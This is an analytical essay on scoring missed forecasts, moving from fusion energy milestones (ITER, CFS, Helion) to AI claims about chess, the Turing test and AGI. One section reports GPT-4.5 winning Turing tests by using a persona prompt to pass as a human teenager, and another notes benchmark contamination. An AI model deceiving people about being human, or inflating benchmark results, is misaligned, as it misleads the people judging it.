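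The forecast failed as TIME reported it, but the agency later read it in a way that made it true. Bhabha's phrase "liberating fusion energy" is loose enough to cover a reaction that produces only a few neutrons. But his next sentence was about the world's energy problem, and a plasma that consumes far more energy than it releases does nothing to solve that. It is fairest to count the forecast as a miss. The agency's reading is a mild case of goalpost shifting, which the agency partly acknowledges by saying "in some sense".

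According to an anecdote in Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, journalists at the following conference asked Bhabha how much longer he thought fusion would take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two". The arithmetic is slightly off, because the second conference came three years after the first. Still, the answer shows how a forecaster keeps to a date. If nothing has changed, the expected wait should shrink by a year for every year that passes.

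### ZETA and Cockcroft's ten years

Early in 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, a leader of Britain's atomic research, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a controlled nuclear reaction had taken place in ZETA, a British machine that ran an electric current through a plasma so that the current's magnetic field squeezed it. According to the IAEA booklet, newspapers turned this claim about a past experiment into proof of "H-power" and a sun made in Britain. The British withdrew the claim within months. A few unusually fast particles had made the plasma look much hotter than it was, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from IFP, a Washington think tank.

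Cockcroft's forecast that September, when he summed up the second Geneva conference, was much more careful. He defined break-even as the point "where the energy generated by fusion equals the energy input", and he agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that reaching it "may well take ten years". He thought it would then take at least ten more years to find out whether an economic power station was practicable. He therefore expected an answer in 1978 at the earliest, and it could have been no, but a newspaper could easily shorten his forecast to "fusion power in 20 years".

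He left "energy input" undefined, and "may well take" could be an estimate or a minimum. But if only the laser light counts as input, the first experiment to break even was NIF's shot of December 2022, 54 years after 1968. No magnetic machine of the kind he was discussing has yet broken even. This is about as clear a slipped date as the early record offers, because the milestone is still recognisably the same. Others at the conference were more pessimistic. A senior IAEA official wrote in an internal memo that month that "industrial fusion" was very far away, if any of the current approaches worked at all.

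### Five budgets, five dates

By the 1970s forecasters had started to write their conditions down. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the US government's energy research agency, gave five schedules for a demonstration reactor and called them Logics. Congress and the White House would choose among them by deciding how much to spend.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
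|---|---|---|---|
| I | an arbitrary level of basic research | possibly never | no total given |
| II | growing, but new projects wait for money | early 21st century (costed to 2005) | $16.2 billion |
| III | ample but "reasonably limited" | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | money a secondary limit | early to mid-1990s (costed to 1993) | $14.8 billion |
| V | every reasonable request met at once | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

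The slower plan, Logic II, costs more in total than Logic IV because the laboratories have to be kept running for 12 more years. A government that chose Logic II would, however, have paid less each year.

This plan lists physics and engineering results as variables separate from the budget and estimates their effect on the schedule, though people often quote it as though it showed that the date depended only on funding. Under Logic III, with the same funding, good results from the tokamak experiments would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would push it back to 2005. Poor results would lead the planners to reassess the tokamak altogether, leaving no date for the reactor.

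Four years later, the U.S. Congress set a national goal in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980), which called for an engineering test machine with at least a burning plasma (one that supplies most of its own heat) by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The act's opening gave the plant's deadline as "before the end of the twentieth century", and Carter (1980) gave it as "by the year 2000" in his *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement*. A plant that started up in early 2001 would have met the "turn of the twenty-first century" deadline but arguably missed the other two.

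The act's goal looks like a slip of about two years from Logic III's 1998, but a chart of the two dates would compare two different kinds of plant. ERDA wanted the demonstration reactor to show "economically competitive" production of fusion power, while the act defined a demonstration plant as one that "need not be economically competitive" with other sources. Congress wrote down its definition but did not mention that it was easier to meet than the one in ERDA's plan. This is definitional drift rather than goalpost shifting, because nobody built either plant and the change never affected whether a forecast was judged to have been met.

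Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reports that the Energy Department argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

### The money that never came

The usual reply to jokes about fusion's missed dates is that the forecasts assumed funding that governments never provided, which is largely true of the plan and the act. According to the act, progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and the faster programme would need its budget doubled within seven years, before inflation. IFP reports that the programme never received the money. The act allowed the department to sign contracts only to the extent that later spending bills permitted.

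By IFP's figures, US fusion funding peaked in 1984 at $468.5 million. If that figure is in 1984 dollars, it was worth roughly $295 million in the plan's 1978 dollars, since consumer prices had risen by about 60 percent. For 1984, Logic II called for $413 million and Logic III for about $650 million. Funding then declined, and IFP puts it consistently below even Logic I, the level that later became known as "fusion never".

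The condition was not met, so the planners were neither right nor wrong about 1998. By 1985 the department had changed the goal itself. Office of Energy Research (1985) planned to develop fusion "as a future energy option", a goal with no date or test by which it could be judged late.

Supporters of fusion sometimes say that with proper funding a reactor would have been running in the 1990s. The record of the machines that did get money makes this doubtful. The plan expected TFTR, the big American tokamak, to start in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in 1982, which is close to punctual for a machine of that size. The designers of TFTR and Europe's JET meant them to reach breakeven, and Japan's JT-60 had an equivalent target without tritium. None of the three met its target in the 1980s. ERDA had defined breakeven as fusion power equal to the power needed to "heat and confine" the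 plasma. Read literally, that includes power for the magnets, so it is harder to achieve than a scientific gain of 1, which TFTR also failed to reach.

Robert Hirsch, the official who started the planning exercise in December 1975, said ten years later that the tokamak was probably an impractical reactor design. He blamed its complicated shape, which a bigger budget would not have changed.

The programme had no machine to follow TFTR. The government mothballed a large magnetic machine at Livermore the day after workers finished building it, and later cancelled it without running an experiment. Between 1990 and 1996 it cancelled three successive tokamak designs, two of them smaller and cheaper replacements for the one before. More money would very likely have produced answers sooner. The plan left open whether those answers would have been good enough for a power station by 1998, and we still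 don't know.

The funding argument doesn't apply to the older forecasts. Neither Bhabha nor Cockcroft made money a condition in the passages that the IAEA printed. Bhabha's forecast came due in 1975 and Cockcroft's in 1968, both before the American cuts began. US funding rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977.

### Is fusion always 30 years away?

The saying has changed along with the forecasts. According to IFP, physicists in the 1970s joked that a fusion reactor was always 20 years away. In later versions the figure was 50 years, then 40, and lately 30.

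In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. They recorded how many years away fusion was supposed to be in each of 45 publications dated 1985 to 2022. They separated forecasts for a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid from forecasts for the first commercial plant, then fitted a line to each group to see whether the wait had been shrinking.

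A shrinking wait can still mean a receding date. If a publication in year *y* gives a wait of *W* years, it expects fusion in the year *y* + *W*. So if the wait changes by *s* years for each calendar year, the expected date moves by

1 + *s* years per year.

A forecast that keeps the same date has *s* = −1. The joke has *s* = 0, and the reactor that Turchi recalled has *s* = +1.

Takeda and colleagues found slopes of −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial plants. (One sentence in their text swaps the two, but their table has them this way round, and refitting the commercial line from the published list agrees with the table.) The waits got shorter, which they present as progress, but these slopes mean that the expected date still moved later by 7.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 5.7 years per decade for a commercial plant.

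Neither slope is statistically significant. Their p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so scatter this wide would often produce slopes of that size even if the true slope were zero. Takeda and colleagues don't print margins of error, but their other figures imply 95 percent ranges of −0.66 to +0.15 for demonstration and −1.06 to +0.19 for commercial plants. Both ranges include zero, the slope that would fit the joke. A slope of −1, which would mean the forecast date held, falls outside the first range and only just inside the second. The straight-line fits therefore don't support the conclusion that the saying "is proven wrong, technically speaking", although the number wasn't always 30.

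Another problem is that the data include the joke that fusion is "always 50 years away". Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who repeated it more or less believed it, so they entered it as a forecast of 50 years. At least ten of the 26 commercial entries are versions of the saying. They entered 50 for a 2011 book that aimed to "dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away. Another of these entries comes from a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Leaving those ten out makes the commercial slope steeper, at about −0.58, so the jokes did not make the trend look better than it was, even though the number in them fell from 50 to 30. With only 16 entries left, the steeper slope is no more significant than the original.

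The entries don't all describe the same event either. The "demonstration" group is supposed to cover fusion power on the grid, but it includes a 2020 article that gives 2035 for the first burning plasma and a 2006 article about when engineers might finish a design.

Curved lines fit the data better and are statistically significant. Takeda and colleagues took their most quotable numbers from the demonstration curve. Adding each wait to the year it describes gives the arrival years below.

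| Forecasts from about | Wait in years | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

(The waits match the curve best a year earlier, in 1992, 2002 and so on, which would bring every arrival forward by about a year.)

The first row is weak because only one demonstration entry dates from before 2000. That entry is a 1989 report with the phrase "10 or 20 years away", which largely determines how optimistic the early 1990s appear.

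In the last two rows, the expected year didn't move in a decade, unlike in either of the earlier decades in the table. But both figures come from a smooth curve, not from asking the same experts in 2013 and 2023. On that curve, the date kept receding until about 2017 and then moved about a year earlier. The mix of forecasters had also changed by then. Takeda and colleagues credit private companies with much of the optimism around 2020, and their latest entries include companies' own plans for the 2030s. So the average may have stopped receding because the physics improved or because newcomers with earlier dates joined the sample, and in either case the date could still be wrong.

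### ITER's two changes

More than two dozen countries are building ITER, a large tokamak in the south of France, and they have changed both its goal and its dates. According to IFP, the original 1997 design was for a machine that would ignite, produce 1,500 MW of fusion power, cost $10 billion and be finished in 2008. The United States pulled out in 1998. The partners then redesigned ITER to cost $5 billion and produce 500 MW, with a gain of 10 and no plan to ignite.

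A gain of 10 is a real reduction, though a smaller one than it may sound. The alpha particles that stay in the plasma carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so with a gain of *Q* they supply *Q*/5 units of heat for every unit from the heaters. Their share of all the heating is

*Q*/(*Q* + 5).

At a gain of 10 the plasma provides two-thirds of its own heat, which is enough for a burning plasma but not for ignition. The partners openly announced this change along with the lower price. Anyone who scores the 1997 forecast should still use ignition as the test, and ITER will fail that test even if it meets every goal of its present design.

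The second change, in what "first plasma" means, is harder to see. When construction began in 2006, the partners expected the machine to come online in 2016. A schedule adopted in 2016 moved "first plasma" to 2025. This would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, mainly to show that the parts worked together. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a schedule that dropped the early test as a separate stage. The first plasmas would now come in 2034, at the start of a research campaign in a much more complete machine.

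| ITER milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Brief first-plasma test | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research operation | no direct equivalent | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

First plasma has slipped nine years. That is a fair measure of the delay in first lighting up the machine, but it compares a quick test with the start of real experiments. The bottom two rows compare like with like and show slips of three and four years. It would also be misleading to conclude from those rows that the project is only four years late, because it is decades behind the 1997 plan and the machine is less ambitious than the one planned then.

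### Private dates in late 2026

The best-funded private company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 to build smaller tokamaks with stronger magnets. A funding round in July 2026 brought its total to $4 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). If CFS misses its next date, it will find it harder to blame a lack of money than the planners of 1976 did.

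That date belongs to SPARC, the company's test machine in Massachusetts. In 2021 CFS was aiming for a gain above 1 in 2025. It later planned first plasma for 2026 and a gain above 1 for 2027. Brandon Sorbom, its chief science officer, now says SPARC will be switched on in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* still gives 2027 for net energy. The gain target has therefore slipped by two years without being redefined, and the planned time between switching SPARC on and reaching that target has shrunk.

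CFS is clear about what it means by "net fusion energy". The title of a post on its own blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), puts "Q>1" next to the phrase. Explanations by others can be less clear, as when International Business Times says that SPARC would release more energy than the reaction needs "to sustain it". Readers can easily take this to mean more than the machine consumes, but a gain of 1 does not count the electricity SPARC draws, and SPARC has no turbine to generate any.

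An outsider could check the SPARC claim if CFS publishes the fusion power, the heating power and how long both lasted, and says whether it subtracts the power still going into warming the plasma, as JET's physicists did. The criterion is good, but CFS both runs the experiment and announces the result.

ARC, the power station that CFS plans to build in Virginia, has a simpler test. It should produce about 1.1 GW of fusion power and send roughly 400 MW of electricity to the grid, where the supply can be measured independently of CFS. CFS expects to connect it in the early 2030s. In 2018 the company's founders talked about putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years, or by 2033, so the date has roughly held so far. But "early 2030s" doesn't specify a final year, so it is unclear whether a connection in 2034 would meet the forecast.

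In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers "validating the physics" of ARC. The papers are useful because other physicists can examine the assumptions behind the 400 MW figure. But they can't validate the physics of a plasma that nobody has made yet, and SPARC's results will be a much better test of the models.

Helion, a company in Washington state, is harder to judge. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current into the capacitors that powered the shot, so there is no steam turbine. In 2021 Helion said that its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. According to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*, Helion announced in February 2026 that Polaris had produced measurable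 fusion from deuterium and tritium and had reached 150 million degrees. Those are respectable results, but neither is net electricity, and a reader who remembers only that Helion "hit a milestone" may confuse the two.

A claim of "net electricity" also needs to specify which equipment's power use is counted. According to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said in October 2026 that today's power electronics lose 5 to 10 percent of the electricity passing through them, and that halving the loss could double a fusion system's output. If so, the output is only about 2.5 to 5 percent of the electricity circulating through the machine. With a margin that thin, whether the machine produces net electricity could depend on whether Helion counts the pumps and cooling. Outsiders can't check the claim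 until Helion says where it measures the output.

Its other promise is a contract, announced in 2023, to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Helion is building Orion, the plant for this contract, in Malaga, Washington. In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) described the Microsoft timeline as uncertain. In October, UA.News reported that Helion was still aiming for 2028. Hedging on a date is at most a date slip, not the goalpost shift in Neuhauser's headline. Helion would be shifting the goalposts if it delivered something easier, such as a short burst of power from Polaris, and said it had kept its promise.

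Orion's electricity would have to travel through the grid, so outsiders could find out whether any arrived. They would find it harder to decide whether it was enough, because the companies mentioned at least 50 MW after a year of building up output when they announced the deal. A plant that first delivers a small amount of electricity in December 2028 could therefore be on time under the announcement's wording and still be a year away from the 50 MW that most people remember.

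## Weighing the charge that critics keep raising the bar for AI

In fusion, most of the people who gained from a changed definition were building or promoting a machine, whereas in AI the builders often accuse critics of changing the definition. They complain that whenever a computer does a task that seemed to need intelligence, critics decide that the task never needed it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this "AI effect" in *Machines Who Think*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation".

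The best-known version of the charge is a saying by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Only Tesler's own wording is a charge that people move the bar for intelligence, because people can stop calling something AI without changing their minds about what counts as intelligence. For example, few people now call software that plans driving routes AI, though it came out of AI research.

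Neither wording identifies anyone who accepted a test before a machine passed it and quietly rejected it afterwards. Enough old statements about chess and the Turing test survive for us to look for such a person.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, founders of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They hoped that building one would teach them how people think.

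Hofstadter also tied chess to general intelligence. In the book that printed Tesler's saying, he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. Programs that good would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Others had already said that such games were a poor guide. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from a computer at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His reasoning about checkers applies equally to chess.

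In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. After Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue that Deep Blue did think about chess. He said that denying this was like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because its wings don't flap.

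Hofstadter raised his standard for intelligence after a machine had met it, but this was not goalpost shifting, because he announced the change and said that he had been wrong. His old view implied that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would have general intelligence. He had little choice but to give that view up, because Deep Blue plainly had no general intelligence. It won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't have discussed poetry or even played checkers. Scientific American cites Hofstadter for the view that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" to keep humanity special, but he had a better reason for his own change in 1996.

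The other sources don't show a single critic changing position. Newell, Shaw and Simon were promoters of AI, and Moravec had discounted board games nine years before Kasparov lost. Combining the hope of 1958 with a dismissal in 1997 like Moravec's earlier one gives the appearance of hypocrisy, but no single person held both views.

### Turing's forecast and the claim of 2014

In 1950 Alan Turing forecast that by about 2000 a machine would fool the average questioner at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He meant the figure as an estimate of progress by that date, though many people have since treated it as the pass mark. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) uses a stricter reading of the test, in which a machine passes only if questioners cannot reliably tell it from a person.

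Turing seems to have had an easier and a harder version of his test in mind. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance.

Turing also predicted a change in language. By the end of the century, he wrote, "the use of words and general educated opinion will have altered so much" that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He expected the definition of thinking to shift in the machines' favour, the reverse of the AI effect.

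No program had won convincingly by the end of 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges, never awarded its grand prize and closed in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. It fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers used Turing's 30 percent as the pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges an excuse for its gaps in knowledge and odd English.

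Goostman's result met the 1950 forecast 14 years late, and only barely. With so few judges, the 95 percent range around 33 percent runs from about 19 to 51 percent. The program was never indistinguishable from a person. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give it as an example of a program that exploited superficial cues and gullible, non-expert judges. The complaint about expertise is partly unfair to the forecast, since Turing specified an average questioner. The worry about fallible judges also predates Goostman by fifty years. Jones and Bergen trace it to a 1964 paper by Keith Gunderson.

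### GPT-4.5 in 2025

Jones and Bergen's own experiment is much better evidence. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each questioner chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. This three-party format is harder for the machine than a one-to-one chat because the questioner has a real person to compare it with. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained.

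The machines were three large language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the questioners were paying attention. Two of the models had a persona prompt in some games, with instructions on what sort of person to imitate. The table gives the percentage of games in which the questioner took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
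|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed by Jones and Bergen's standard with the persona but did not reliably pass without it. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they picked the real person. Both models also met the 30 percent mark in Turing's forecast without the persona when the two groups are combined. The forecast had therefore come true by 2025, 25 years late. The 30 percent mark looks rather weak as a test, however, because a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific volunteers.

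The typical game lasted only 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, each limited to 300 characters. The questioners were laypeople who got no bonus for being right. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not claim to know much about the world. Goostman's persona provided much the same kind of cover.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks could explain a failure but not a success, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. This is only partly convincing, because a machine can also win by not sounding like the questioner's idea of a chatbot. Some questioners chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Only 12 percent of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined, while 61 percent included small talk. Not knowing something was one of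 the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and doesn't directly test intelligence.

Some researchers responded by proposing a harder version of the test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for keeping the test and adds a quiz beforehand and bonus payments. It also describes an experiment in which questioners identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations, each lasting about seven minutes. With only ten trials on an older model, the experiment doesn't show whether two more minutes would have exposed GPT-4.5. Adopting the new rules raises the bar, but openly, and GPT-4.5's 2025 result still stands under the old rules.

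Several critics set their terms long before GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so if Kapor dismisses a five-minute pass, he is applying rules he had already agreed to. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even a perfect performance would not prove that a machine understood anything, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that it would not prove that the machine was intelligent. Their arguments may be wrong, but GPT-4.5's pass gave them no reason to change their positions.

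It is harder to find anyone who treated the Turing test as decisive until 2025 and then dropped it without comment. The thin news coverage that Scientific American points to is some evidence of how interested the public was, but it doesn't show that any particular person changed a standard.

### An unfair bar or a poor test

The charge can hold even if every individual critic has been consistent. Few of the people who cited the Turing test added that a pass would mean nothing. In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard reports that a friend suggested imagining today's systems being shown to people in 1995. The friend thought most of them would have called the technology's intelligence humanlike. If they would have, and most people now don't, then the public standard has risen. The new standards also seem to apply only to machines. People misremember things, fail at unfamiliar tasks and believe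 falsehoods, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

The defence begins with the fact that human abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well on one part of an intelligence test will probably do well elsewhere. Machines needn't follow that pattern. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that beat the average human score on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. The sensible conclusion was that an IQ score is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

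The same reasoning applies to chess, and a little arithmetic shows how far a success can lose its force. Suppose that someone in 1990 gives a future machine a 10 percent chance of being generally intelligent. She thinks that a general machine would beat the world champion with 90 percent probability and a narrow one with only 5 percent. If the machine wins, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67 percent.

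If she then learns that a narrow machine would also have won with 90 percent probability, the same formula gives 10 percent, her starting estimate. This revision is fair because she has learned that her test couldn't distinguish between the two kinds of machine.

This also explains why the bar nearly always moves up. Nobody can be sure that a task can be done without general intelligence until a machine does it that way, so honest critics would tend to downgrade the task as a test of general intelligence just after a machine had managed it.

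To answer this charge, critics need independent evidence that the machine lacks the other abilities the test was supposed to indicate. Deep Blue's critics had that evidence in 1997, because the machine could only play chess. GPT-4.5 could also write programs, translate and answer questions about history, so a critic who dismisses its Turing test result has to name specific things it can't do, and these become harder to find as models improve. Dismissing the result as "only conversation" is a weaker argument than "only chess" was, because a conversation can be about almost anything.

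### Has AGI already arrived?

By 2026 the argument had largely shifted from single tests to AGI itself. The policy researcher Helen Toner notes that serious people claimed its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. She argues that AI abilities are now so uneven that a system can meet one definition of AGI and fall well short of another. Both groups may therefore be describing the same systems accurately.

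The most careful claim of arrival came from four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment, who is Benjamin.) They argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already qualify. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that the capability they treat as decisive is flexible competence across many fields, at a depth that we would accept from a person. They look for it in three tiers:

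- ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what a Turing test measures;
- expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human achieves.

They think the leading models have reached the first two, and that the third would be superintelligence. They do not think general intelligence requires perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking. As Chen summarizes it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

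Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this lowers the bar. They argue that the decisive capability is reliable, flexible performance in situations that are new to the system, and that good scores on known tests can't establish it. They note that developers increasingly train systems on benchmarks or on closely similar data. They also argue that AGI originally meant this kind of flexible performance, citing Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

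So others had named the capability well in advance. One of the three deniers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also has a long record of his own. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he complains that people have told him for a quarter of a century that a little more data would fix the problem next year. The deniers haven't changed their position on this point.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that matching human behaviour isn't enough, because a very different process can produce the same output. In their example experiment, language models often rated news sources as people did but were confident where people held back. That could be a good reason to distrust the models. But Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, as the reply presents it, covers what an agent achieves and doesn't mention its inner process. A machine that reliably reached its goals in every new environment would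 satisfy that definition however strange its workings. If the reply treats the right inner process as a condition for AGI, that condition comes from elsewhere, such as the philosophical tradition of Searle and Block.

Their economic evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite two analyses from 2023 of how many workplace tasks AI could do, which are of little use for judging the models of 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Such a small effect could mean that AI is weak, or that firms are slow to adopt very capable AI.

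"Reliable in new situations" also has no pass mark, so a critic can name the capability decades ahead and still move the bar by asking for a little more of it each time. Marcus has done more than most to prevent this. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if judges whom both accept decide that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

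Four of the tasks might be expected of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert, who would have to write legal briefs with no invented cases and 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, a Nobel-calibre discovery, and the conversion of arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The one clear change to the list made it easier. After a mathematician raised concerns, the two men softened the proof task in a published note.

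In September 2026, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that OpenAI's Astra model was AGI, Marcus answered with this list. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports his estimate that Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a separate definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks. The dates don't support that, since the tasks go back to essays from 2023 and 2024 and the separate definition appeared in 2025, after the bet. But Forrester has a point, because someone with two published standards can answer each new claim with whichever one the machine is further from meeting.

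Forrester's other complaint, that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, is stronger. To win the bet for Brundage, a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four, so it would have to produce at least one Pulitzer-calibre book, Oscar-calibre screenplay or Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any human could do eight of the tasks. The two men agreed only that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer lacks it, so a score of one or two out of ten can't refute Huang.

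Huang's September claim can't be refuted because he didn't define AGI, and neither did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In March, Huang had at least been answering a definition, because the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. According to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, Huang said that the time was now, then added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He had in mind an app that is popular for a couple of months, which is a lower bar than running a company, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

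Brockman, however, had described a standard earlier in the year. R&D World quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there" and expected, within a couple of years, an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he personally thought AGI had arrived. A better model had come out in between, so he may have honestly revised his estimate. But Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society reproduces. It would be generous to call that "almost any" task, although benchmark tasks aren't a fair sample of office work. Brockman should say whether his earlier description still applies.

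Marcus forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. At one point, the 54 Metaculus forecasters gave him an 83 percent chance of winning the bet. Days after Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof and that Astra helped check it. If mathematicians accept the proof, the judges will have to decide whether it is a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, which will test whether the tasks are judged consistently. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so anyone who wanted to raise the bar could easily argue that the proof doesn't count.

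## Comparing AGI forecasts that rest on different definitions

Differences in definition affect forecasts of AGI as well as claims that it has arrived. If one forecaster predicts AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, they may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may agree about that but define AGI differently.

### What each definition would count

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify whether "most" means most tasks, most jobs or most wages, or whether physical work counts. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which Toner lists beside the charter's. A highly intelligent chatbot that needs a person to direct every step could meet the looser definition but not the charter's.

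Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system by how broad its abilities are and how well it performs compared with skilled adults. A "competent" general system matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile. A forecast that uses this definition therefore needs to name a level. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system could rate highly while a person still directs it.

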